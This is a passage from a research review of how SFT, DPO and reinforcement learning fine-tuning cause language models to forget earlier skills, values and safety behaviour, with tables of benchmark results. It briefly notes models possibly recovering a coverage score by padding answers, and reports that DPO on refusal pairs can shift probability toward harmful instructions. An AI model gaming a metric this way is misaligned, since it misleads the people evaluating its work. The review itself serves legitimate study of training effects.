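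Some of the largest changes are not clearly losses. Under SFT, reply length fell by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, which users who are short of time might prefer. On prompts with the question cut off, Gemma's score for attempting an answer fell by 54.9% because the model refused more often. Pointing out that the question is missing would be a sensible response, so a lower rate of attempted answers need not mean a worse model. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting, but they accept that whether a change is harmful depends on how the model is used.

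The experiments showed no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. Model family mattered more. Qwen's performance was generally more stable than Llama's or Gemma's, except in other languages.

### DPO after SFT

Many developers run SFT first and DPO second, and in CapTrack, DPO reversed some of the losses from SFT. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the starting model after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. Its score for covering the important points of a question went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Mathematics scores partly recovered and programming scores recovered less consistently, while the models remained worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns.

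Such a quick recovery suggests that SFT had changed some of the models' habits without removing the underlying ability. But the preference data included general chat, reasoning and coding, so DPO may also have retaught some skills. The coverage score can also favor longer replies, because it counts how many points from a reference answer appear in the reply. Thede and colleagues note that a model may have recovered its score by padding its answers.

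### GRPO with a learned reward

Thede and colleagues also trained three of the medium-sized models (Qwen 3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) with GRPO on about 41,000 legal samples. The average change was around −4%, close to the change with DPO. Llama had larger losses in following instructions and keeping to an output format.

The reward in these runs came from a model trained to judge legal answers, with no automatic check of correctness, so the result belongs with preference tuning and provides little direct evidence about RLVR. It shows that GRPO can damage particular skills while average performance stays fairly steady. For example, a reward model for legal quality may not penalise broken formatting if it wasn't trained to.

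### The price of limiting the damage

Thede and colleagues tried two common ways of keeping a trained model close to its starting point. Model merging combines the trained model's weights with the starting model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a setting called the rank.

Model merging and LoRA both reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new skill. The more weight a merge gave to the trained model, the better it did on legal tasks and the more it lost elsewhere. Raising the LoRA rank or the learning rate had the same effect. Several merging formulas changed the size of this trade-off, but none eliminated it. Merging after SFT and then applying DPO recovered some of the legal performance while keeping part of the protection against forgetting.

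Changing the data did not reliably reduce forgetting either. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal set with general data from Tülu 3, some skills held up better and others worse. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects. Old material clearly helped with InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text, while the general data in CapTrack consisted of instructions and preference pairs.

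### Why DPO may move a model only a little

One likely reason is the shrinking weight that DPO puts on each pair. In the notation used earlier, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad m=\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\,]$$

The scaled margin $m$ starts at zero, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls as it grows:

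| Scaled margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

When a pair reaches a margin of 4, its weight has fallen to about one twenty-eighth of its original value. SFT doesn't weight whole answers this way. Its updates also shrink as the example's tokens become more likely, but where several tokens would be reasonable, SFT keeps pushing the model toward the one in the example. Rafailov and colleagues tried their method without the weight and found that it could make the model degenerate.

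However, the weight is only a partial explanation. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a scaled margin of 4 requires a difference of 40 between the two log-ratios. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that means raising the probability of every token in the better answer by about 10 per cent and lowering it by about as much for every token in the worse one. A model can change noticeably before the weight gets that small. In addition, Thede and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides its updates by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, AdamW partly cancels the effect.

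The subtraction inside the gradient probably matters too, because the two answers to a prompt usually share a language, a topic and much of their format. Raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of the other leaves these shared features roughly unchanged, whereas SFT on the better answer alone would push the model toward all of them.

The frozen reference model provides another limit. The ideal solution to DPO's objective satisfies

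$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{reference}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the average reward gained. This follows because the ideal model must do at least as well on reward minus penalty as a model that has not moved. The limit is loose, though. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward rises by 1, the KL divergence can be as high as 10, which would make a typical answer about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference. And Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), who derive this bound in *Style-Debiased DPO*, point out that a model trained for too long can overshoot the ideal solution anyway.

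### Likelihood displacement

A change that is small on average can still be dangerous. DPO can make the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one, and the lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they found that the probability can shift to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one.

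Suppose a model has three possible replies to a dangerous request. It says "I can't help with that" 50 per cent of the time, "I won't help with that" 40 per cent of the time, and gives harmful instructions the other 10 per cent. A developer then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the first refusal to the second. Afterwards, the model might give the first refusal 30 per cent of the time, the second 2 per cent, and harmful instructions 68 per cent. Training would still have succeeded by the only standard DPO applies to the pair, its loss. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.577, because the probability of the second refusal fell proportionally far more than that of the first.

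When the preferred and rejected answers are both refusals, the model represents them in nearly the same way, so an update that makes the rejected one less likely tends to make the preferred one less likely too. Razin and colleagues confirmed that similar pairs cause this effect, and showed that it can make a model less safe when it is trained to refuse unsafe prompts. They identified the pairs responsible using the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), a score derived from the model's internal representations of the two answers. In their experiments, removing pairs with high length-normalised CHES scores prevented the loss of safety.

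Displacement might have contributed to the weaker refusals that Thede and colleagues saw after DPO, but their results don't show whether it did, and their extra SFT term would normally counteract it.

### Losing facts that the model had just learned

Yamamoto and Kawahara ran into a related problem while trying to teach models new facts. They first gave instruction-tuned models continued pretraining (more next-token training on plain text) on thousands of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for. They then used DPO to make the models recall those facts more accurately, with the correct reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

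The trouble was that the model's own answer was often right as well. In such a pair, the two answers differ only in length and wording, and DPO lowers the probability of a correct answer for no good reason. The damage was greatest in the models that had most of these pairs:

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
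| Qwen3 8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Style-debiased DPO, the proposed remedy, uses a judge model to find pairs whose rejected answer is correct and reverses the preference in those pairs. It also weights the reversed pairs so that the pull toward one style cancels out at the start of training. For example, with two unreversed pairs and three reversed pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of two-thirds, so the net pull is $2 - 3\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0$.

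On Qwen3, ordinary DPO cut accuracy on the new facts by 36 points, but the average over six general benchmarks rose by 0.9 points and so did not reveal the loss. The benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge (science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). These scores can't show whether DPO erased the facts.

For their own method, Yamamoto and Kawahara report little loss of general ability. The averages, which they give as fractions, are easier to read as percentages:

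| Facts taught | Instruction-tuned Llama | After continued pretraining | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of 265 articles and stories | 65.8% | 59.5% | 58.7% |
| Facts that change over time | 68.2% | 61.0% | 59.7% |

Preference tuning lowered the models' average scores by 0.8 and 1.3 points, far less than the 6.3 and 7.2 points they had already lost in continued pretraining. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the losses from preference tuning as within measurement error, but both are somewhat larger than the error they quote, ±0.5 percentage points. The 1.3-point average includes a 4.4-point fall on GSM8K.

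Half of the training data in these runs was general preference pairs, a protection that many other runs lack. The experiment doesn't show how much of the stability came from these pairs. The models had also lost several points just before the preference stage, so they may have had less left to lose. In a separate series of measurements on the article experiment, most of the full-length runs ended about 1.4 to 1.6 points below their starting average. One run of ordinary DPO lost only 0.2 points, but it had hardly changed on the trained task either.

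### Several rounds of DPO

A developer may train a model to be harmless and later train it to be more helpful. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second round of training undoes the first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct with DPO and LoRA on one preference and then on another, using four datasets and trying both orders. The second round used the model from the first round as its reference model, so DPO no longer tied the model directly to the original.

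Their accuracy score is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the better answer by a wider gap than the original instruction-tuned model did. A score of 50 per cent means no overall change, and a model could score below 50 while still ranking most pairs correctly.

| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | Score on the first preference after round one | After round two |
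|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
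| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The second round of training weakened the first preference in five of the eight cases, by between 5.6 and 10.7 points, but never brought its score down to 50. On UltraFeedback, training for either honesty or instruction following also improved the other. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness signal was strong enough to survive helpfulness training, but helpfulness held up much less well after harmlessness training.

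The first round, harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, also had side effects. It left the model with a helpfulness score of 38.1 per cent, which means that on most pairs its preference for the more helpful answer was weaker than the original model's. This is closer to ordinary forgetting than the effects of the second round, because the original model already had that preference.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the two preferences conflicted directly. If their gradients pointed in opposite directions, learning the second preference would reverse the first. The cosine between the gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for a right angle, averaged between −0.007 and 0.028 in every case. That makes a direct conflict unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against interference in general. The LoRA matrices contained about 84 million trainable parameters, and almost any two directions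 in a space that large are close to a right angle. Even a slight overlap could do damage over hundreds of training steps.

The scores come from the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, not from replies the models wrote. Bhandari and colleagues also did not test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. Their experiment shows that one preference can displace another, but it provides little evidence about how much unrelated skill a model would lose in a second round of DPO.

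### Changing the reward and the prompts separately

Comparisons between preference tuning and RLVR usually change both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. Each run used PPO with 5,000 prompts and no KL penalty. The prompts came from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from an automatic verifier or a learned reward model.

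Most of their runs started from pretrained base models, but they also trained one instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct. Its results include scores on Arena-Hard, a test much like AlpacaEval, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.6% | 54.9% | 51.4% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
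| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 46.8% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Web prompts, verifier | 42.6% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 47.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 47.2% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 35.1% | 45.9% |

None of the four runs lost more than one point on any of the nine tests that Yin and colleagues used, five of which appear here. Reinforcement learning with a reward model preserved the model's mathematics and coding skills about as well as RLVR did, and it improved conversation far more. The chat run used no reference answers, yet it finished 3.6 points above the starting model on MATH500.

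These results are encouraging for both kinds of reinforcement learning, but the tests don't cover refusals or other languages, where CapTrack found DPO's clearest losses. They also omit strict instruction following, where CapTrack found that GRPO hurt Llama. The gain on GPQA, a four-option science test, is also doubtful. The starting model scored 10.1 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent, so it must often have failed to answer in the expected form. Training roughly doubled that score in three of the four runs, but better formatting could account for much of the rise.

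Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6 per cent on MATH500. SFT on 5,000 chat conversations lowered its score to 46.2 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning on 5,000 chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 79.2 per cent. The two runs used different answers and training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but training on chat data evidently doesn't have to hurt mathematics.

Yin and colleagues also trained the 4B model with the two rewards in sequence, and here the order mattered. After chat training with the reward model, it scored 61.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. A second stage of RLVR on mathematics lowered that to 52.2, while RLVR on web questions left it at 60.4. The nine-point fall is a case of RLVR weakening a conversational skill the model had already learned. On Arena-Hard, which also tests open-ended replies, the model showed no such loss, scoring 79.4 before the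 mathematics stage and 80.2 after it.

The opposite order, RLVR on mathematics followed by chat training, raised MATH500 from 79.8 to 83.2 per cent. Arena-Hard reached 80.3, but AlpacaEval 2 reached only 48.8, compared with 61.2 after chat training alone. Mixing the two kinds of prompts in a single run under the reward model gave 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. This kept most of both gains and avoided a second stage that could undo the first.

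## Training in one domain and testing in others

Chen and colleagues used five tests to look for lost skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues used six. Other groups have trained models on a single subject, usually mathematics, and tested them across a wider range of fields. In these experiments, SFT still does far more damage on average, but reinforcement learning also lowers some scores by several points. A model's progress on its training task poorly predicts which scores will fall.

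### A survey of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released reasoning models. They sorted twelve benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and healthcare exams), and tasks that need little reasoning. The last group contains IFEval, CoQA, HaluEval and MC-TACO. In CoQA, models answer a series of questions about a passage, and in HaluEval, they judge whether an answer contains made-up information. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long a holiday lasts.

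To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For a group $g$ of $n$ benchmarks, they first average the relative change in score, where $s_b$ is the starting model's score on benchmark $b$ and $t_b$ is the trained model's:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{t_b-s_b}{s_b}$$

They then divide the change outside mathematics by the change in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}}=100\times\frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{math}}},\qquad \mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}}=100\times\frac{\Delta_{\text{non}}}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

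If mathematics improves, a negative index means the other group got worse. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive index.

That looks like a clear win for reinforcement learning, but the two groups of models had different origins. All six reinforcement learning models started from pretrained base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had much more to lose. Four of the IFEval results illustrate the problem:

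| Released model | Method | Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-7B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained base | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.0% | 47.7% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 32B, pretrained base | 83.8% | 59.8% |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | Qwen 2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 79.1% | 75.9% |

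The two 7B models ended up equally good at following instructions, so one counts as a success and the other as severe forgetting only because their starting scores differed. The 32B models reverse the usual pattern, losing 24 points under reinforcement learning and 3 under SFT.

### The same mathematics questions for both methods

Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which both methods started from the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same set of about 47,000 mathematics questions. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept those with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before it answers ("thinking") or reply directly, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of solution. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarded correct final answers.

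| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, direct | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| CoQA | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 28.2% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 40.7% |
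| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 38.2% | 66.1% | 74.0% |

The GRPO model improved on every test here, including those far from mathematics. The SFT model trained on thinking solutions improved almost as much in mathematics but lost 27 points on IFEval.

These runs also show a weakness of the index. The thinking SFT model lost 65 per cent of its starting score on the average non-reasoning test, and the direct SFT model lost 45 per cent. Yet the direct model has a much worse index, −250 against −41, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics and the direct model gained little.

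Some of the SFT losses may come from how the models answer. Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B with thinking switched on and off. With thinking on, it scored 42.9 per cent on IFEval and 5.5 per cent on HaluEval. With thinking off, it scored 90.5 and 70.7 per cent. The weights were identical, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The grading programs probably had trouble with the long reasoning, and the thinking SFT model may have lost points for the same reason.

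This doesn't explain everything, since the direct SFT model did just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval. The replies also show signs of a real problem. When asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email, the GRPO model did both, but an SFT model spent thousands of tokens repeatedly questioning what the instructions meant and never wrote the email.

### The same data on an instruction-tuned model

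The controlled experiment used only a pretrained base model, so it doesn't show how the same training would affect an instruction-tuned model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the mathematics data from Huan and colleagues. They ran 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 questions, and SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B.

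They then used four mathematics tests and 14 others. The table gives starting scores in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen base: start | SFT | GRPO | Gemma instruction-tuned: start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (average of 4)** | 28.8 | +26.4 | +12.1 | 34.6 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | −10.6 | +5.9 | 30.5 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | −9.1 | +2.6 | 24.4 | −17.5 | −3.4 |
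| DELTA (coding) | 11.4 | −8.4 | −0.2 | 9.6 | −9.1 | +4.3 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | +13.7 | +4.9 | 38.1 | −5.3 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | +7.5 | +11.8 | 69.3 | −19.7 | −4.3 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 39.2 | −4.9 | −0.5 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | −26.8 | −8.2 | 43.3 | −34.0 | +9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 | −42.2 | +4.2 | 36.7 | −36.7 | −4.2 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | −10.2 | +41.8 | 52.3 | −50.7 | +26.3 |
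| IFEval | 66.2 | −44.2 | −6.6 | 69.3 | −45.4 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | −35.8 | −6.7 | 61.2 | −61.2 | −1.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | +16.7 | +13.5 | 76.5 | −9.1 | −8.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | −25.5 | −8.4 | 27.3 | −21.1 | −1.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | −49.5 | −7.7 | 77.1 | −28.2 | −1.2 |
| **Average of the 14 others** | 38.2 | −16.0 | +3.4 | 46.8 | −26.0 | +0.9 |

Reinforcement learning can cause losses outside its training domain. After GRPO, Gemma got worse on ten of the 14 tests and Qwen on six. Gemma's average change is positive only because of CoQA, which is scored by comparing the words of a reply with a short reference answer and so probably favors short replies. Without CoQA, Gemma lost 1.1 points on average. Most of its losses were small, but it lost 8.4 points on MC-TACO, nearly as many as under SFT.

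The gain in mathematics predicts these losses poorly. SFT and GRPO improved Gemma's mathematics by about the same amount, but one model lost 26 points elsewhere while the other roughly held steady. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's GRPO training raised its scores in both mathematics and coding, but its IFEval score fell by 9.5 points from the start of training, compared with 6.6 without them.

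The safety results cover both GRPO and SFT, whereas Joshi and colleagues tested safety only after SFT. GRPO lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma's two safety scores by 1 to 2 points each, while SFT lowered them by 21 and 28 points.

Several of the SFT figures are unreliable, though. Both SFT models scored exactly zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test where guessing would be right about half the time, so they almost certainly didn't answer in the expected form. Cheng and colleagues tested the SFT models with thinking switched on, and on Science they cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, so a model that was still reasoning at that point could not have answered.

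HEAD-QA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything; they compare the probabilities it gives to fixed answers. SFT lowered Gemma's score by 4.9 points on HEAD-QA and 9.1 on MC-TACO. These drops are still forgetting, but they are much smaller than the 26-point average.

The smaller changes also differ between the two studies, although Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used GRPO to train the same base model on nearly the same questions. In one study, the model's IFEval score rose by 0.8 points and its HaluEval score by 5.0. In the other, they fell by 6.6 and 6.7. Even before this training, the model scored 10.7 per cent on ACPBench in one study and 54.3 per cent in the other, so the prompt and grading rules evidently matter a great deal. A single drop of 5 points in one such study is therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

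### Why the two models moved in opposite directions

Training Qwen and Gemma with GRPO on the same mathematics questions moved their scores in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests. On ACPBench, Qwen rose from 54.3 to 66.1 per cent while Gemma fell from 69.3 to 65.0. On MC-TACO, Qwen rose from 50.0 to 63.5 while Gemma fell from 76.5 to 68.1. One likely reason is that Qwen still had to learn how to answer questions. The two models ended up with similar scores, which would fit with training having taught Qwen habits that Gemma already had and disturbed some of Gemma's better ones.

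This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen lost 8.2 points on ToolUse and Gemma gained 9.3. In one example, where the task was to request facts about axolotls from a software tool, the Qwen base model made one correct call and stopped. After GRPO, Qwen made the same correct call, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong. Some errors are harder to attribute to format. In a HaluEval example, the trained Qwen model replied in the right form but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first.

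Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the strategies the models use. In their theory, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use strategies that worked on the training questions, which helps on other tasks that need the same strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones. Because Qwen and Gemma tended to use different strategies before training, the same rewards could change their behaviour in different ways.

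They have some evidence for a change of strategy. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after GRPO, and had a language model sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the base model's answers used three methods, while all 16 answers after training used binary search. They analysed only Qwen's answers to mathematics, science and coding questions, so this evidence doesn't directly explain why Gemma behaved differently.

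### Why Gemma lost more from a Qwen teacher

After SFT, Gemma did worse on all 14 other tests, while Qwen did worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teacher, Qwen3-32B, was a better match for Qwen than for Gemma. Its solutions probably resembled what Qwen3-14B-Base would have written, so SFT had less to change. Gemma was trained on unfamiliar wording and methods, and SFT changes a model most on tokens to which it had assigned low probability.

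The mathematics scores fit this account. Training on the same solutions raised Qwen's mathematics average by 26.4 points and Gemma's by only 2.4, so Gemma lost more in other domains despite improving less in mathematics.

But Gemma's larger loss is partly due to its higher starting scores on HaluEval and CoQA. Both SFT models ended at 0 per cent on HaluEval, 1.6 on CoQA, and between 22 and 24 on IFEval. On both safety tests, the Gemma SFT model finished above the Qwen one. GPQA and ACPBench provide better evidence for a mismatch, because Qwen improved on them and Gemma got worse. A direct test would also train both students on a Gemma teacher's solutions, to see whether the pattern reverses.

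### More results on instruction-tuned models

Qwen and Gemma differ in much more than instruction tuning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, removed most of the other differences by running the same GRPO training on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each on one kind of problem at a time. The two coding benchmarks gave these scores:

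| Training data | Base: HumanEval | Base: MBPP | Instruction-tuned: HumanEval | Instruction-tuned: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.1% | 64.8% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 82.0% | 39.2% | 78.1% | 53.6% |
| Countdown | 23.8% | 35.4% | 79.9% | 61.2% |
| Knights and knaves puzzles | 60.4% | 51.8% | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Logic grid puzzles | 74.4% | 61.6% | 70.7% | 63.8% |

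The instruction-tuned model's scores were steadier. Its worst result was a 12-point drop on HumanEval, while the base model lost 46 points on the same test after training on Countdown. Training on code lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 50.8 per cent but raised the instruction-tuned model's from 69.0 to 72.0. Li and colleagues found that many of the base model's answers had an inconsistent format, so the grading program could not find the result. Format probably also explains why mathematics training moved the base model's two coding scores in opposite directions.

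The instruction-tuned model still had some large losses, including on tasks close to the training task. Training on knights and knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, raised the score on those puzzles from 10.1 to 99.1 per cent but lowered the score on ZebraLogic, another set of logic puzzles, from 31.5 to 17.9. The model's Countdown score rose early in training on logic grid puzzles but ended at 2.5 per cent, down from 24.4 before training. The puzzle runs made 25 passes over the data, compared with one or two in the direct comparisons, so long training on a narrow set of problems may be riskier than those comparisons suggest.

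Li and colleagues also changed the template, the fixed text around each question. The instruction-tuned model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 73.2 per cent on MATH500 with the template used in training, but only 1.8 per cent with Qwen's usual template. The model could still do the mathematics, but testing it only with the usual template would have suggested that it had lost nearly all of that ability.

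Other instruction-tuned models lost little or nothing. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. Its mathematics scores rose by 6.5 points, and its scores on coding, medicine, law and finance rose by 1.4. This agrees with Yin and colleagues, who found no loss above one point in the same model. Hu, Zhu and colleagues also applied the same recipe to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had built by SFT on R1's answers. That model gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere. The gap between the trained domain and the others widened during training, then levelled off.

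Training on another subject can also help mathematics. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning on instruction following alone, with a language model as the judge, raised the MATH500 score of Cohere's Command R7B by 2.0 to 2.6 points. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), the pretrained base model Qwen3-4B-Base improved at mathematics after GRPO in any of four domains, while its scores on logic and puzzles depended mostly on training in those domains. A study that tested for forgetting only with mathematics would therefore probably underestimate it.

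### Compassion values

All of these tests measure skills or safety behaviour, but Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether further training weakens a moral outlook. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained it on either general helpfulness or coding, using SFT on 5,000 examples or GRPO on 1,500. A judge model scored how well the replies to 30 English questions took animals' interests into account.

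| Training | Helpfulness data | Coding data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| SFT, 5,000 examples | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, 1,500 examples | 15.4% | 30.3% |

This is a rare case of reinforcement learning doing more damage than SFT, and it did so with less than a third as many examples. Seawell and colleagues think that reinforcement learning changes a model more per example, and that their reward models did not reward concern about animals.

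The comparison has too many confounds to support a general conclusion about the two methods. The helpfulness runs used different prompts for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO rewards came from learned reward models, even for coding, so these runs are not RLVR. The reward model for helpfulness was also different from the one for coding. GRPO used fewer examples than SFT but made more updates, about 375 for 1,500 prompts in batches of four, while the SFT runs stopped after at most 250 and kept their best checkpoint.

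The starting model is also unusual because it was a pretrained base model with a small amount of added training on one value. A value learned that way may be easier to remove than one that a developer reinforces throughout instruction tuning. The measurements are also unstable. On 67 English questions about moral reasoning, the coding SFT model beat the helpfulness SFT model by 25.5 points in one evaluation and by 2.8 points in another.

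The results are still a useful warning about learned rewards. If a reward model does not account for whether replies express a value, the reward does nothing to preserve that value and may favour replies that leave it out. On-policy data does not prevent this, because the reward itself pushes the model away from its earlier behaviour.

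## Experiments on training with the model's own outputs

RLVR differs from SFT in that it trains on on-policy answers, uses wrong answers, can include a KL penalty, and weights answers by their advantages. Any of these differences might protect old skills. Several groups have changed one at a time, and most of their results suggest that the protection comes from continually training on fresh answers from the model itself. Later experiments suggest that such answers help a model keep its skills but don't guarantee that it will.

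### Four objectives on one task

Shenfeld and colleagues tested two of the ingredients together. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on the chemistry questions from their main comparison, using four objectives:

| Source of the answers | Ignores wrong answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in its current state | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

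In 1–0 REINFORCE, the model writes answers, and training raises the probability of the correct ones and ignores the rest. Each update is therefore a small step of SFT on answers that the model has only just written. SimPO works on pairs, with the loss

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the correct GPT-4o answer also used for SFT, and $y_l$ is an incorrect answer from an outside model. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because a simpler loss, which only raised the probability of $y_w$ and lowered that of $y_l$, was unstable.

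Learning from mistakes did not appear to protect old skills. GRPO and SimPO both learn from mistakes, but GRPO retained only about as much as 1–0 REINFORCE, which does not, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. At the same chemistry accuracy, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, had also moved less from the starting model in KL divergence.

The success of 1–0 REINFORCE is the most informative result, because the method differs from SFT mainly in where the answers came from and when they were written. However, the GRPO runs sampled 64 answers per question, and if the 1–0 REINFORCE runs did the same, the model trained on many correct solutions to a question, while SFT repeated a single one. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task.

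### Why SimPO and DPO gave different results

The SimPO result seems to conflict with CapTrack, where DPO did far less damage than SFT. DPO also used fixed pairs there, so if off-policy data were enough to cause heavy forgetting, DPO should have caused it too.

One possible reason is that SimPO has no reference model. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer a log-probability 20 higher than the right one, as can easily happen with long answers. SimPO's weight on that pair starts close to 1 and is still 0.73 when training has closed the gap. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 and, with $\beta$ at 0.1, falls to 0.12 over the same change. SimPO therefore keeps making large updates on the pair for longer. But the lack of a reference model doesn't always lead to a larger change. If the starting model already favours the right answer by 20, SimPO's weight is practically zero from the start, while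 DPO's is again 0.5.

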